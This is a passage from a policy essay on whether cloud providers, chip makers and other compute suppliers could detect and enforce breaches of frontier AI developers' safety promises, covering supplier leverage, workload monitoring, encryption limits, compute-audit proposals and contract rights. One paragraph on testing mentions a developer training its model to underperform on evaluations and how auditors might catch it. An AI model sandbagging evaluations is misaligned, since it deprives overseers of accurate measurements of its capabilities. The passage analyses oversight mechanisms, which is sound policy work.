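Pressure from lenders also takes effect slowly, at least on a developer with cash reserves. In June 2026 the investment firms Apollo and Blackstone and the chip company Broadcom announced a platform that was seeking about $35 billion in debt. A separate company borrows the money, buys the chips and leases them to Anthropic (Tech Times, 2026, *Anthropic AI Safety Warning Meets $35B Compute Deal*). Lenders could delay an expansion by refusing to fund the next purchase. But at the end of September Anthropic had about $147 billion in cash, short-term investments and unused credit, roughly twice what its compute and infrastructure commitments require over the next twelve months (Sean, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*, citing the amended S-1 of 2 November).

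Cloud providers also run marketplaces where their customers can buy access to a developer's models. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic grows more reliant on Google, Amazon, Microsoft*, these channels brought in 48% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026, up from 11% in 2023. If one provider removed Anthropic's models, Anthropic's revenue would fall quickly, but by less than 48%, because it sells directly and through all three of the largest clouds. Removal by Microsoft might have almost no effect on OpenAI, which, according to Epoch AI, has received no share of the revenue from the models Microsoft hosts since the two companies renegotiated their deal in April 2026. Some of Microsoft's customers might buy from OpenAI instead, and OpenAI would keep that revenue.

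### Losing a cloud provider

Suppose a developer gets 40% of its compute from one cloud provider and 30%, 20% and 10% from three others. If the largest provider cuts it off, the developer keeps 60% of its compute. If the others then replace half of the loss, it gets back to 80%. If only the smallest provider cuts it off, the developer keeps 90%, or 95% after the others replace half of the loss.

At the end of 2025 Anthropic depended even more on one supplier, Amazon. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon's own Trainium2 chips made up about half of Anthropic's capacity, measured by power, and Anthropic also rented other chips from Amazon. It has since spread its orders. Sean calculates that Anthropic would pay Google about $16.5 billion a year, Amazon $11.0 billion and Microsoft $6.7 billion if it paid its minimum commitments in equal yearly amounts. Those payments split roughly 48%, 32% and 20%,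 not counting SpaceX, the smaller clouds and leased chips. Spending is a poor measure of computing power, but 40% seems about right for the largest supplier's share of Anthropic's computing power.

A deal Anthropic made in May 2026 suggests that other suppliers could replace half of such a loss. Epoch AI counts compute in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia's H100 chips that would match it on paper, and its central estimate for Anthropic at the end of 2025 is 1.19 million. A 40% loss would have been about 476,000. In the May deal, Anthropic agreed to rent the whole of Colossus 1, a SpaceX data centre in Memphis, which would come online for it within the month, as Ji reported in *Anthropic strikes SpaceX deal to fuel Claude Code growth*. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts Colossus 1 at about 300,000 H100-equivalents, so this deal alone would have replaced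 more than half of the loss in about a month.

I wouldn't count on a developer repeating this. Colossus 1 was available because SpaceX had moved its own training to a newer site, and Epoch AI thinks Anthropic may be paying a large premium for it. Anthropic would also need a larger deal next time. Some forecasters expect it to have 5 to 6 gigawatts of capacity by the end of 2026, and replacing half of a 40% loss would then take at least a gigawatt, more than three times the 300 megawatts at Colossus 1.

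Spare capacity is also scarce. Epoch AI reported in May that the price of renting a GPU had risen by about 30% this year. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* reports that Anthropic buys capacity 12 to 18 months ahead and says its customers want more than it can supply. Much of suppliers' current power depends on this shortage.

A developer must also be able to use whatever replacement it finds. Epoch AI warns that chips with the same rating can perform quite differently depending on the task. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Anthropic has spent years building software that assigns work to chips from Amazon, Google, Nvidia and AMD, which reduces its dependence on any one supplier. A developer that has used only one type of chip would probably find it harder to switch suppliers.

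Even if a developer can't replace the compute it loses, it can choose which uses to cut. Tom's Hardware estimates that in the first half of 2026 Anthropic spent at most 27% of its compute budget on serving paying customers and at most 7% on free access, which leaves at least 66% for training, research and internal use. If a developer with this mix lost 40% of its compute but kept serving all its paying and free users, it would have to cut training, research and internal use by about three fifths, from 66% of its original compute to 26%. That would be painful, but the developer might still be able to fit one training run into what remained by canceling other experiments.

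If a developer breaks a promise to pause by training a dangerous model on Google's machines, Amazon can make the breach expensive by suspending the developer, but only Google can interrupt the run. Even then, the developer can resume the run elsewhere from a saved copy of the model, unless the other large suppliers also refuse to host it. Using several suppliers therefore protects a developer's ability to finish a particular run better than it protects the developer's business as a whole.

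### Refusing to sell more chips

A company that has sold a chip generally can't take it back or switch it off, but it can refuse to sell more, stop sending software updates and withdraw technical support. The chips it has already sold keep working, though perhaps less securely and efficiently over time.

Refusing to sell a developer new chips hurts it mainly because its rivals keep growing. If the developer's compute stays flat while its rivals' compute grows 2.5 times a year, the rivals have √2.5, or about 1.58, times their original compute after six months. The developer's compute relative to theirs has then fallen to about 63% of its starting level, and it falls to 40% after a year. A rate of 2.5 times a year may be too low for the leading developers. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's computing power grew about fourfold in both 2024 and 2025, and the developer's relative compute would fall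 to 50% after six months if its rivals grew that fast.

On the other hand, a chip embargo takes time to weaken a developer. CoreWeave said in May 2025 that it needed about three months to install new hardware, although it had cut this to weeks by the end of the year. If rivals' capacity grows 2.5-fold a year, a developer with three months' worth of chips already on the way keeps up for three months and still has about 80% of its relative capacity after six. Its relative capacity falls to 60% after almost seven months without those extra chips, or nearly ten with them. Losing the cloud provider that supplies 40% of its capacity would reduce it to 60% immediately.

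A chip maker's refusal to sell to a developer doesn't stop a training run that is already under way. The developer may even reach the next dangerous threshold without buying another chip, because, as Heim and colleagues note, scientific progress keeps reducing the compute needed for any given level of capability. Refusing to sell can punish or deter a breach, but it is a poor way to make the developer pause in time.

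### Developers that own their compute

OpenAI and Anthropic are unusual among the leading developers in renting nearly all their compute. Epoch AI's *Who owns the world's compute?* reports that Google holds about a quarter of all the AI compute sold since 2022, and that around three quarters of Google's share comes from chips it designed. Its AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, gets its compute from its parent company, so no outside cloud provider can suspend it.

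Meta owned roughly 10% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, mostly in Nvidia chips. Epoch AI estimates that Meta's frontier AI division rented only about 9% of the compute it used, and perhaps none. That share should rise as Meta's deals with outside clouds take effect, including one with CoreWeave worth $14.2 billion through 2031. SpaceX trains its Grok models mainly at its own data centres in Memphis, and has become a large supplier to Anthropic, with deals worth up to $120.5 billion through 2029.

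The chip embargo case above applies to Meta and SpaceX, which still need a steady supply of Nvidia chips. Google would lose less if Nvidia refused to sell to it. An outsider that wanted to slow Google's purchases would probably have to work through the companies that manufacture its chips, and those companies can affect only Google's growth.

If cloud providers enforced safety promises, OpenAI and Anthropic would face a serious sanction, but three of their main rivals would face little or none. Google would enforce Anthropic's promises while no outside cloud provider enforced Google's, and Anthropic could reasonably refuse that arrangement.

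Such a scheme would also give developers another reason to stop renting from cloud providers, as Anthropic has begun to do. Under what it calls Anthropic Direct, partners find the land and power and run the data centres, while Anthropic leases the compute directly. Forlini reports rent of $125.2 billion over five years, excluding interest. Anthropic expects the arrangement to make up a growing share of its compute investment. It cites economic reasons and a wish to depend less on competitors, but does not cite a fear of sanctions.

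The owner of chips leased to Anthropic may have less control than a cloud provider has. Neither Anthropic nor the lessor can cancel the Broadcom leases unless one of them defaults, according to Reuters' *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout hinges largely on deals*. If Anthropic broke a safety commitment, the lessor would have to let it keep the chips unless the breach counted as a default. Such a supplier has most of its power before it signs, when it can still refuse to provide the capacity the developer needs.

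### What a supplier stands to gain or lose

The model above counted only the profit a supplier would lose on its sales to the developer, but many suppliers also own part of the developer. Amazon owns roughly 9% of Anthropic, according to a Bloomberg calculation published in Hindustan Times. Reuters' *Anthropic IPO prospectus lays bare deep dependence on Big Tech partners* (2026) reports that Anthropic is seeking a valuation of about $2 trillion. At that valuation, Amazon's stake would be worth about $180 billion, more than the $110 billion that Anthropic must pay Amazon for compute over ten years. If Amazon suspended service to Anthropic and Anthropic's share price fell by a tenth, Amazon would lose $18 billion on paper, compared with about $11 billion a year in minimum payments.

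Amazon's stake in Anthropic gives it a strong reason not to act against the company, but no vote. Its shares carry no voting rights, its ownership cannot exceed 12%, and it has neither a board seat nor an observer, according to Mint's *Explained*. Google also holds non-voting shares. The cover of Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes the holders of this class of stock as mainly "strategic business partners". If either company wanted to discipline Anthropic, it couldn't vote against the directors, so it would have to complain privately or interfere with supply.

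Other suppliers have similar ties. AMD has committed to buy up to $5 billion of Anthropic stock while supplying it with compute. Cape Fear Advisors note that Broadcom has guaranteed $29 billion of the roughly $35 billion that a separate company borrowed to buy chips for Anthropic. Broadcom might therefore have to pay if a suspension by another supplier left Anthropic unable to meet its rent.

But Amazon, Google, Microsoft and SpaceX also compete with the developers they supply, because they all develop their own models. Anthropic warns in its filing that suppliers could "prioritize their own compute needs" and learn things about its business that help them compete. A supplier could put its own needs first without formally suspending a developer's service. Anthropic also lists the risk that a supplier might raise the price of its compute, which would be harder to challenge than a cut-off,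 especially when prices are already rising.

There is no reason to expect a supplier's shareholding in a developer and its own ambitions in AI to cancel out and leave it neutral. Its response to a breach could depend on its commercial position rather than on how dangerous the breach was. If its own models were selling badly, it might overlook the breach to protect its investment in the developer. If it were about to launch a better model, it might enforce the commitment to weaken a competitor.

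Take-or-pay contracts, which require the customer to pay for reserved capacity whether or not it uses it, complicate matters further. Sean lists Anthropic's latest minimums as $121.3 billion to Google by July 2033, $110.0 billion to Amazon by April 2036 and $44.9 billion to Microsoft by June 2033. Together these are about 31% of the $895.4 billion Anthropic has signed for. If it spends less than the minimum with Google or Amazon, it pays the difference. The filing is recent, and the figures have changed quickly. In September, according to Reuters, the minimums were $111.1 billion for Google and $31.4 billion for Microsoft. Reuters also found that about 80% of the $518 billion Anthropic then expected to spend either could not be cancelled or was owed regardless of use.

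OpenAI's commitments are harder to check. Observer's *Anthropic Strikes Major Compute Deal With Google, Echoing OpenAI’s Chip Alliances* (October 2025) listed a five-year, $300 billion partnership with Oracle and deals for 10 gigawatts of compute with Nvidia and 6 gigawatts with AMD. These announced totals don't show how much OpenAI would owe if it stopped using the capacity.

Take-or-pay contracts make a pause more expensive for a developer. If Anthropic stopped training, it would still owe the three large clouds an average of about $34 billion a year. It could recover some of the cost by using the idle machines to serve customers, since it says demand exceeds what it can supply. But that revenue would shrink as its models gradually fell behind its rivals'. The contracts also help the enforcer by making it expensive for a developer to leave a strict supplier for a lenient one.

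A supplier's incentive to suspend a developer depends largely on whether the developer must keep paying during the suspension. Anthropic can cancel its contract with Amazon if Amazon commits a material breach and doesn't fix it. If cutting Anthropic off counted as such a breach, Amazon would risk losing the entire $110 billion, about 19% of the cloud business its customers had committed to as of the end of September. But a supplier that could suspend a developer, keep collecting the minimum payments and rent the machines to somebody else would be paid twice for the same capacity, which would give it a reason to find breaches.

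While compute is scarce, a supplier may not need the developer's minimum payments, because other customers would quickly rent any freed Nvidia chips, perhaps at a higher price. The supplier would then lose less profit by cutting a developer off, so it would be less reluctant to do so. A custom chip, however, can make the supplier almost as dependent on the developer as the developer is on the supplier. Amazon would find it harder to resell Trainium2 capacity, because Anthropic is by far the largest outside customer for those chips. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic may have been using around 58% of all Trainium2 capacity at the end of 2025.

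If a supplier suspends a company for training a dangerous model, and this frees a large block of compute, the most likely buyer is another frontier developer. Unless that developer has made a matching promise, it could use the same machines to train a similar model.

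## How a breach would be detected and declared

A supplier can't punish a breach that nobody has found. In the case imagined at the start, the developer's cloud provider could see that many chips were in use and could probably guess that they were being used to train a model. But it couldn't see the results of the biological test, so it couldn't know that the training broke a promise.

In the earlier model, *p* was the probability that someone detects a breach and formally declares it. Detecting and declaring are separate jobs, and whoever is well placed to detect a breach may be a poor choice to rule on whether one occurred.

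### What a cloud provider can see

Cloud providers already collect a lot of data about their customers, mostly to bill them and keep the machines working. Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024), in *Governing Through the Cloud*, examined providers' privacy policies and interviewed commercial providers to find out how much this data could reveal.

A provider knows its customers' names, billing addresses, bank details and internet addresses. Customers can fake much of this, which is little problem when a frontier developer is spending billions under its own name but could hide extra machines it rented through a shell company. Banks face similar tricks and investigate who ultimately owns a high-risk client. Heim and colleagues suggest that cloud providers could do the same for the few customers who rent enough machines to train a frontier model.

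Billing records are harder to fake, because the provider has to know which machines it rented out and for how long. They also show the maximum amount of training a customer could have done. A customer that rents 100,000 chips for 30 days, each capable of at most 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second, can perform at most about 2.6 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations on them. If the customer promised to use no more than 10<sup>27</sup> operations to train any model, the provider can tell, without knowing what the customer ran, that no training run confined to those machines in that month broke the promise.

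This is much less useful for a frontier developer. Anthropic had an estimated 1.19 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. Running at 40% of a peak speed of 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second each, they could pass 10<sup>27</sup> operations in about 24 days. Anthropic's total usage would look normal whether it had trained one enormous model or a hundred small ones, so someone has to find out how it divided the compute.

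The provider's technical measurements can help detect a breach. Providers track power consumption and the traffic between machines, and some also record how heavily each chip and its memory are used. In 2024, Heim and colleagues expected a frontier training run to keep tens of thousands of chips busy at a fairly constant rate, with regular patterns of communication between them and little traffic to the internet. They proposed that large customers declare what they are running. The provider would compare each declaration with an automated guess based on its measurements, and investigate if the two disagreed or the guess was uncertain.

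Heim and colleagues cite classifiers that reached 95% accuracy at distinguishing AI workloads across ten model designs, using a public dataset of more than 3,000 jobs. But researchers ran most of the jobs in such studies themselves, on a narrow range of hardware, and had no reason to disguise them. A developer hiding a run could alter its pattern, though this would probably slow the run. It could also split the work among several providers, so that each saw what looked like an ordinary customer. Detecting the full run would then require combining the providers' records.

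Scher and Thiergart's *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2024) is more pessimistic about classifying jobs by measurements such as power consumption. It assumes the cheat is a well-resourced government, which is a harder opponent than a company. Still, a frontier developer probably knows more than its cloud provider about what its training runs look like from outside. Training has also become harder to recognise because developers now improve models partly by having them attempt many tasks and rewarding the good attempts. Generating those attempts is inference (running a model rather than adjusting it), the same work the machines do when serving customers.

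Other suppliers see less. A chip maker knows what it delivered, and a power company knows how much electricity the building used. A company that leases chips to a developer without operating them may know little more than whether the developer has paid. No outside cloud provider has records of the compute that Google, Meta and SpaceX run themselves. Heim and colleagues want the same duties to apply to companies that supply themselves, but those companies would be monitoring their own conduct.

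### What encryption hides

Cloud providers generally can't inspect a customer's code and data, and they advertise this. According to Lu's *Compute Monitoring* (2025), the three largest providers all offer confidential computing, which processes data inside an isolated hardware environment that the cloud operator can't read. Microsoft and Amazon also let customers keep their own encryption keys, and Google encrypts stored content by default.

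When a customer uses confidential computing, the cloud provider can still see how many machines the customer rented and for how long. But it can't take the more intrusive step of looking inside a suspicious job to see which model is running and what data it is learning from.

The same technology could help an honest developer prove something about a job without revealing everything else. According to the UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*, a developer and an evaluator could agree on a test program, run it on the model in a protected environment and each learn only the result. The board thinks recent chips can already support some such checks, though they are unlikely to withstand every attack by a state.

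Any such check depends on knowing which machine produced the result. SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* reports on an attack in which a user verifies a legitimate server but then sends encrypted data to a compromised one. The researchers tried seven ways of tying the proof to the connection, and none stopped the attack. A later section covers further problems with checks built into the chips.

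### Which promises a supplier could check

| Commitment | What the cloud provider can check | What takes an inspector inside the developer |
|---|---|---|
| Keep training below a compute cap | The most that its own machines could have done | How much went into each model, across all suppliers |
| Pause large training runs | Whether large clusters appear to be training | Whether a run is disguised, or exempt from the pause |
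| Protect model weights | Security of its buildings, hardware and network | Staff access, passwords and encryption keys |
| Test models before release | Whether the developer filed a report | Whether it tested the right model, and what it found |
| Limit the internal use of a model | Almost nothing | Which model did which work |

A pause is easy to check if the developer turns its machines off. But most developers would want to keep serving customers during a pause, using chips that could also be used for training. Scher and Thiergart suggest restricting the data that can flow in and out of small groups of chips. For example, 128 chips could have fast connections to one another but only a slow connection to everything else. The developer could still serve customers with these chips but couldn't efficiently use them in a large training run. A cloud provider could probably set this up without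 seeing any code, since it controls the network. During the pause, the developer might still use the chips to generate data for training afterward. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* identifies this loophole in its own proposal for a pause.

The provider guards the building, hardware and network where the weights are stored, while the developer controls which of its employees can reach the model. If a thief used an employee's password, the provider might see nothing unusual. If the thief got in through the provider's network, the provider would be at fault and should not be asked to judge whether the developer had broken its security promise.

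Testing is even harder to check from outside. Scher and Thiergart point out that an inspector must confirm that it is examining the correct model, protect both sides' secrets, and use tests that measure what they are supposed to measure. A developer might also train its model to do badly on a test. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting and policy group, thinks auditors could probably detect this by training the model further on the tested skill and having AI systems search the developer's research records for signs that the developer had done this.

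A supplier could check the paperwork, though. The UN Scientific Advisory Board describes an arrangement in which a developer notifies its government or an international body before training a highly capable model, and the cloud provider confirms the notification before granting access to its computers. A missing notification would be the kind of visible trigger Schelling recommended, but a provider that checks only whether the paperwork was filed would accept a careless safety report as readily as a thorough one.

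A supplier would find it very hard to detect a breach of limits on internal use. The AI Futures Project, for example, suggests allowing developers to use only models that finished training at least nine months earlier to conduct or assist AI research. To the cloud provider, an employee using a new model to design an experiment may look the same as a customer using it to plan a holiday. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, adds that the developer could evade such a limit by using another company's model, or by having an outside customer do the research and secretly pass back the results.

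Employees are the best source of information on many of these questions. Scher and Thiergart think whistleblower programmes and interviews could verify a wide range of claims, including those about how a company develops its models. But a cloud provider normally has no right to interview its customers' staff.

### A proposal to audit how developers use compute

In November 2026, two proposals from the AI Futures Project set out how auditors inside a developer might check how it uses compute. Lifland argues that nearly any attempt to slow AI development, other than switching the machines off, needs such checks, because a developer could otherwise do the forbidden work on unmonitored machines. An auditor therefore has to establish both that the visible machines are doing what the developer claims and that there are no hidden ones.

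Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, call their method Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures. It has four steps:

1. **Logging.** The developer records every job, including the type of chip, the time and the person or account responsible. For a research job, the log also points to the code, the datasets and any other jobs or AI agents that it started. For inference, it records the model, the amount of text and whether the output feeds into training.
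2. **Classification.** The developer converts hours on different chips into a common unit. AI systems and human reviewers then decide which jobs count as capabilities work, meaning anything that helps make models more capable, even if it also improves safety. The developer also estimates how much compute sat idle.
3. **Disclosure.** The developer publishes the totals, perhaps every two weeks, with its methods, an estimated error rate and any discrepancies the auditor could not resolve. It also describes about 30 randomly chosen projects that it did not count as capabilities work, so that outsiders can judge whether it classified them honestly.
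4. **Audit.** An independent auditor verifies the disclosure.

In their example, a developer spends 64% of its compute on capabilities research and 19% on serving customers, while 7% sits idle. They want developers to move compute out of capabilities research. In their post announcing the proposal (2026), Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that a 15% cap starting in January 2027 would delay an "intelligence explosion" (very rapid progress driven by AI systems doing AI research) by a year. They say they published quickly and are not very confident in any particular detail.

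Dean and Larsen, who designed the scheme, also argue that the basic version is not robust enough to verify a slowdown, because a slowdown would give developers a strong reason to cheat. They estimate that additional measures could limit the auditing error to about 6% even then. Whether that is good enough depends on the promise. If the auditor missed 6% of total compute, a developer that reported using 14% for capabilities research could really be using 20%, well above a 15% cap. For Anthropic at the end of 2025, 6% would have been about 71,000 H100-equivalents. Hiding that much compute might not do much to undermine an industry-wide slowdown, but it could easily undermine a promise to stop training one particular model.

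The definition of capabilities work is another weak point. Dean and Larsen admit that it is hard to state precisely, and misclassification is one of the attacks that worry them most, partly because it can happen without anyone consciously lying. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) raises the related concern that counting rules could discourage responsible risk management. If safety tests counted against a developer's compute allowance, for example, the developer could free compute for training by testing less.

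In August, the AI Futures Project proposed a way around the classification problem. Developers would have to spend a minimum share of their compute on safety research and publish nearly all the code and results. A developer could still use that share to make its models more capable, but it would pay the full cost and share the benefits with its rivals. The auditor would mostly have to check that the work was public, which is easier than deciding what it was for. But developers might keep their best methods out of the safety experiments to avoid giving them away.

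In Dean and Larsen's scheme, the developer does its own logging, classification and disclosure, and an independent auditor, not a supplier, checks the result. Suppliers' bills are an obvious way to test whether the log is complete. If a developer logged 900 million chip-hours in a month but its suppliers billed it for a billion, the auditor would know that 100 million were missing. Scher and Thiergart describe a similar approach, in which inspectors rerun a sample of the declared jobs and then check whether the remaining unverified hours would be enough for a violation.

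Bills can't show whether the developer labelled a job honestly, or whether another company ran a job on its behalf. Dean and Larsen also count outside compute among their main worries. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* proposes a more intrusive check for countries that don't trust each other. Devices on the network would capture what the machines send and receive, and a secure facility would analyse the recordings and release only the facts both sides had agreed to disclose. The overview says that totals alone, such as the share of compute spent on training, would probably not be enough.

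### Why an alarm needs a second look

Suppose a monitoring system checks a developer every two weeks, and the developer breaks its promise in 2% of those periods. The system catches 95% of the breaches but also raises a false alarm in 5% of the periods without a breach. These figures are invented, and a system that sorts known types of jobs with 95% accuracy would not necessarily find breaches with 95% accuracy.

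In 1,000 periods there are 20 breaches, and the system detects 19 of them. In the other 980 periods it raises 49 false alarms. Only 19 of the 68 alarms, about 28%, are real. A supplier that suspended the developer after every alarm would be wrong nearly three times out of four. A developer that kept its promise all year would still have a 74% chance of at least one false alarm.

Suppose someone reviews each alarm before it counts as a breach, and confirms 90% of the real alarms and 5% of the false ones. On average the reviewer confirms about 17 real breaches and between two and three false alarms, so about 87% of declarations are correct. The share of breaches that lead to a declaration falls only from 95% to about 86%, while an honest developer's chance of a wrongful declaration in a year falls from 74% to about 6%. In the earlier model, where suspension cost the developer $10 billion, the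 average cost of false alarms to an honest developer would fall from $500 million per period to $25 million.

The review helps this much only if the reviewer has new evidence. A reviewer who looks again at the same power readings will probably repeat many of the same mistakes, but one who can read the code or question the engineers may settle the matter quickly.

Investigating an alarm also takes time, and a dangerous training run could continue in the meantime. Heim and colleagues suggest that a provider could limit the compute for a suspicious job while someone investigates. If each alarm stopped one job for three days, false alarms would interrupt an honest developer's jobs for a total of about four days a year. That seems tolerable for the sake of stopping a dangerous run early, especially if the developer can resume from a saved copy.

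### Who should make the determination

The supplier could decide for itself whether a breach has occurred. It can read its own records immediately, without anyone's permission. But its commercial interests could bias the decision, and it has observed the computing job only from the outside. Heim and colleagues recommend keeping verification distinct from enforcement even when a provider does both. For example, a provider might have to act on information from the police that it could not have found itself, or report a violation to the authorities instead of cutting off compute.

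An outside auditor has broader access, but an ordinary audit happens after the fact, and the developer usually pays for it. Alvarez & Marsal's *Verifying The Stack* (2026) proposes a permanent role for third-party overseers of AI deployments, an idea in which the consultancy discloses an interest. The paper leaves open who would accredit the overseers, how to control their conflicts of interest and who would be liable for their mistakes. An overseer that could lose its largest client by declaring a breach would have a reason not to declare one, much as a cloud provider does.

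An embedded evaluator works inside the developer with roughly an employee's access. In the imagined case, the evaluator is the only outsider likely to see the biological test result on the day it arrives. The AI Futures Project would give several independent assessors this kind of access and combine their risk estimates in a weighted average, using the same weights for every company. With averaging, a developer gains less by winning over one assessor. The group still expects companies to press assessors to call their models safe, and thinks it will be hard to build an institution that can resist this pressure. An evaluator who spends every day with the developer's staff may also come to share their view of what risk is acceptable.

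An arbitrator is more detached and can hear both sides before making a contractually binding decision. But an arbitrator has no investigators and decides only the disputes that somebody brings. If the developer and the supplier would both rather keep doing business, neither has to bring one.

A regulator can start a case without the developer's or supplier's agreement and, if the law allows, compel them to produce evidence. But it may lack the staff to understand that evidence quickly, and it may have political reasons to favour or punish a developer. The AI Futures Project considers political bias a greater danger when the rule depends on a subjective estimate of risk than when it sets the same compute limit for everyone.

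The best arrangement probably divides the work. The supplier would provide usage records, and embedded evaluators would establish what happened and have the right to refer a suspected breach without the developer's consent. A regulator, or a standing panel that neither company can dismiss, would then decide whether there was a breach. This process would be excessive for a missing form, which the supplier could act on alone. A separate decision-maker seems necessary for a disputed biological test, because the evaluators know the evidence best but have to keep working with the people they would be accusing.

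### Privacy and the US Constitution

A cloud provider that monitored a frontier developer more closely could also end up monitoring the developer's customers, whose messages pass through the same machines. Dean and Larsen's log would include transcripts of customers' conversations, except where the developer had agreed not to retain a customer's data. Closer monitoring can also reveal commercial secrets, since a provider that trains its own models might learn something useful from the size and timing of a rival's runs, even without reading the code. Each additional person with access to a model could also leak it, so a badly designed inspection could weaken the security that the developer had promised.

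Lu argues that the US Constitution limits what the government can make providers do. The Fourth Amendment restricts unreasonable searches by the government. It doesn't normally apply to private companies, but if a provider monitors customers only because the government requires it, a court may treat the provider as the government's agent. Customers who encrypt their data also have a stronger claim that they reasonably expected it to stay private.

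Under the third-party doctrine, people generally lose Fourth Amendment protection for information they voluntarily give to someone else, such as a bank. Lu thinks this may limit the protection for records of how much compute a customer used, but not for encrypted content.

Lu's other objection rests on the First Amendment, which can prevent the government from compelling speech. A requirement to report objective facts, such as the length of a training run, would probably survive, but a requirement to make subjective judgements about a customer's model would be more doubtful. Reporting duties can easily come to involve such judgements. A rule that the US Commerce Department proposed in January 2024 would have required providers to report foreign customers' training runs if the model could assist malicious cyber activity, but it didn't say how to decide that. Lu also argues that forcing providers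 to write decryption tools would probably be unconstitutional, because courts can treat computer code as expression. Lu made these arguments as a law student, in a journal article about how courts should extend older cases, so a court might well disagree.

For a compute cap, the constitutional problem is fairly small, because a provider's most useful evidence is its billing record. Heim and colleagues would also limit monitoring to customers running very large jobs, which excludes almost everyone. To check commitments on testing or internal use, a provider would have to look at content it has promised not to read, and would still interpret it less well than an evaluator inside the developer. It makes more sense to get this evidence directly from the developer, with its agreement.

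Agreement also matters for the provider's records. According to Lu, whether accepting a provider's terms of service counts as voluntary consent to a search depends on how specific and clear the terms are. A contract would therefore be safer if it named the records the provider will keep, who may see them and what consequences could follow, instead of saying only that the provider may monitor its service.

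## Contracts that give suppliers a right to enforce

A supplier with good evidence of a breach still needs a legal right to act on it. If a cloud provider cut off a developer's access without that right, the developer could sue for breach of the supply contract, even though it had broken its promise to the public. A pledge on a developer's website doesn't normally form part of its contract for compute.

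### What cloud and chip contracts already allow

Standard cloud terms give providers broad powers to suspend customers. Amazon's customer agreement has long allowed it to suspend a customer immediately upon notice if it decides that the customer's use creates a security risk, could expose Amazon to liability or breaches the agreement. Google's terms have typically given customers 24 hours to correct a violation of its acceptable-use policy, with faster action in emergencies. Microsoft has said it will suspend only as much of a service as it reasonably needs to. The policies that these powers enforce mostly forbid crime, hacking, spam and violations of other people's rights, and don't mention a customer's own safety commitments.

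California's SB 53 may indirectly link developers' commitments to their cloud contracts, because it requires the largest developers to comply with their own published frameworks. Cloud policies generally forbid illegal use, so a provider could argue that a training run that breached the developer's framework also violated the provider's policy. But the provider has no duty to make that argument, and may choose not to if it wants to keep the customer.

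Frontier developers also negotiate their own contracts. Infobae's *Anthropic pagará hasta USD 120.500 millones a SpaceX por cómputo* (2026) reports that Anthropic's contracts with Google, Amazon and Microsoft are mostly non-cancellable unless one side commits a serious breach and fails to fix it. A broken safety promise would count as such a breach only if the contract included the promise.

A chip maker sells its chips but licenses the software that runs them, and it can attach conditions to the licence. In late 2017 Nvidia changed the licence for its consumer graphics drivers to forbid most use in data centres, which steered data-centre operators towards its more expensive chips. A similar condition could require a developer to keep its safety commitments. But ending a licence doesn't stop a chip from working, so Nvidia would have to sue or withhold updates, which would take time to have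 an effect.

AI companies impose harsher terms on their own customers. Solicitors Journal (2026) summarises a study of AI vendors' standard terms by the Cloud Legal Project at Queen Mary University of London. Many vendors can end the contract whenever they like and suspend service when the law requires it. Their terms often treat a government order as an event beyond the vendor's control, which excuses the vendor from providing the service but usually still requires the customer to pay. According to the journal, customers can negotiate better terms if the deal is large enough. A developer negotiating a suspension clause with its cloud provider could ask for the same protections, such as proper notice and a quick return to service.

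### SpaceX's claim that it could take compute back

On 6 May 2026 Anthropic announced that it would rent all of Colossus 1. Elon Musk, who had called the company "evil" three months earlier, wrote that he had spent time with its senior staff and been impressed. He added that SpaceX reserved the right to "reclaim the compute" if Anthropic's AI "engages in actions that harm humanity".

Willison (2026), in *Notes on the xAI/Anthropic data center deal*, presumes that Musk would decide what counted as harm, and calls this a new kind of supply-chain risk for Anthropic. The right did not appear in the press release, and Roytburg (2026), in *Elon Musk called Anthropic ‘evil’ 3 months ago*, reports that it was unclear whether the contract included it.

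SpaceX and Anthropic have since disclosed a different right, which lets either company end their computing deal for any reason. Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026) reported the original terms, and Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic and SpaceX* (2026) traced how they changed.

| Date in 2026 | Who described the terms | What Anthropic pays | When either side can leave |
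|---|---|---|---|
| 20 May | SpaceX, in its first public filing | $1.25 billion a month through May 2029 | On 90 days' notice |
| 28 May | Musk, on X | Not mentioned | On 90 days' notice, under a 180-day lease |
| 12 June | SpaceX, in its final prospectus | $1.25 billion a month through May 2029 | On 90 days' notice, after the first three months |
| 26 October | Anthropic, in its own filing | Up to $120.5 billion into 2029, or about $3.1 billion a month at full delivery | On 90 days' notice, after January 2027 for one agreement and March 2027 for another |

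Musk's account surprised people because the May filing had not mentioned a 180-day lease. Three months plus 90 days' notice comes to about 180 days, so he may have been loosely describing the terms SpaceX published in June. But under the interpretation in The Standard's *Musk says SpaceX agreed only six-month Colossus AI lease to Anthropic*, the notice period came after the 180 days, which would make the minimum lease about nine months.

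He also gave a reason for wanting a short lease that has nothing to do with safety. He wrote that SpaceX would offer Anthropic a "reasonable off-ramp", but that he had warned SpaceX might want the chips back if compute became very scarce. Axios' *How Elon grew to love Anthropic* (2026) describes Colossus 1 as capacity that SpaceX's Grok models had never grown enough to use. Cape Fear Advisors' *SpaceX, Adding It Up* reports that Google's contract with SpaceX also has a 90-day exit, so the term looks like SpaceX's usual way of staying flexible.

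Once the non-cancellable periods end, SpaceX can take the compute back without showing that Anthropic has harmed anyone. A right to reclaim it over harm to humanity would then only let SpaceX act faster, but speed matters. A training run of 10<sup>27</sup> operations that used all of Colossus 1 at 40% of its peak speed would take about 96 days, so a developer given 90 days' notice on the first day could almost finish it. Neither side can give notice before January. Until then, the right Musk described, if it exists, would be SpaceX's only way to act on a safety concern without breaking the contract.

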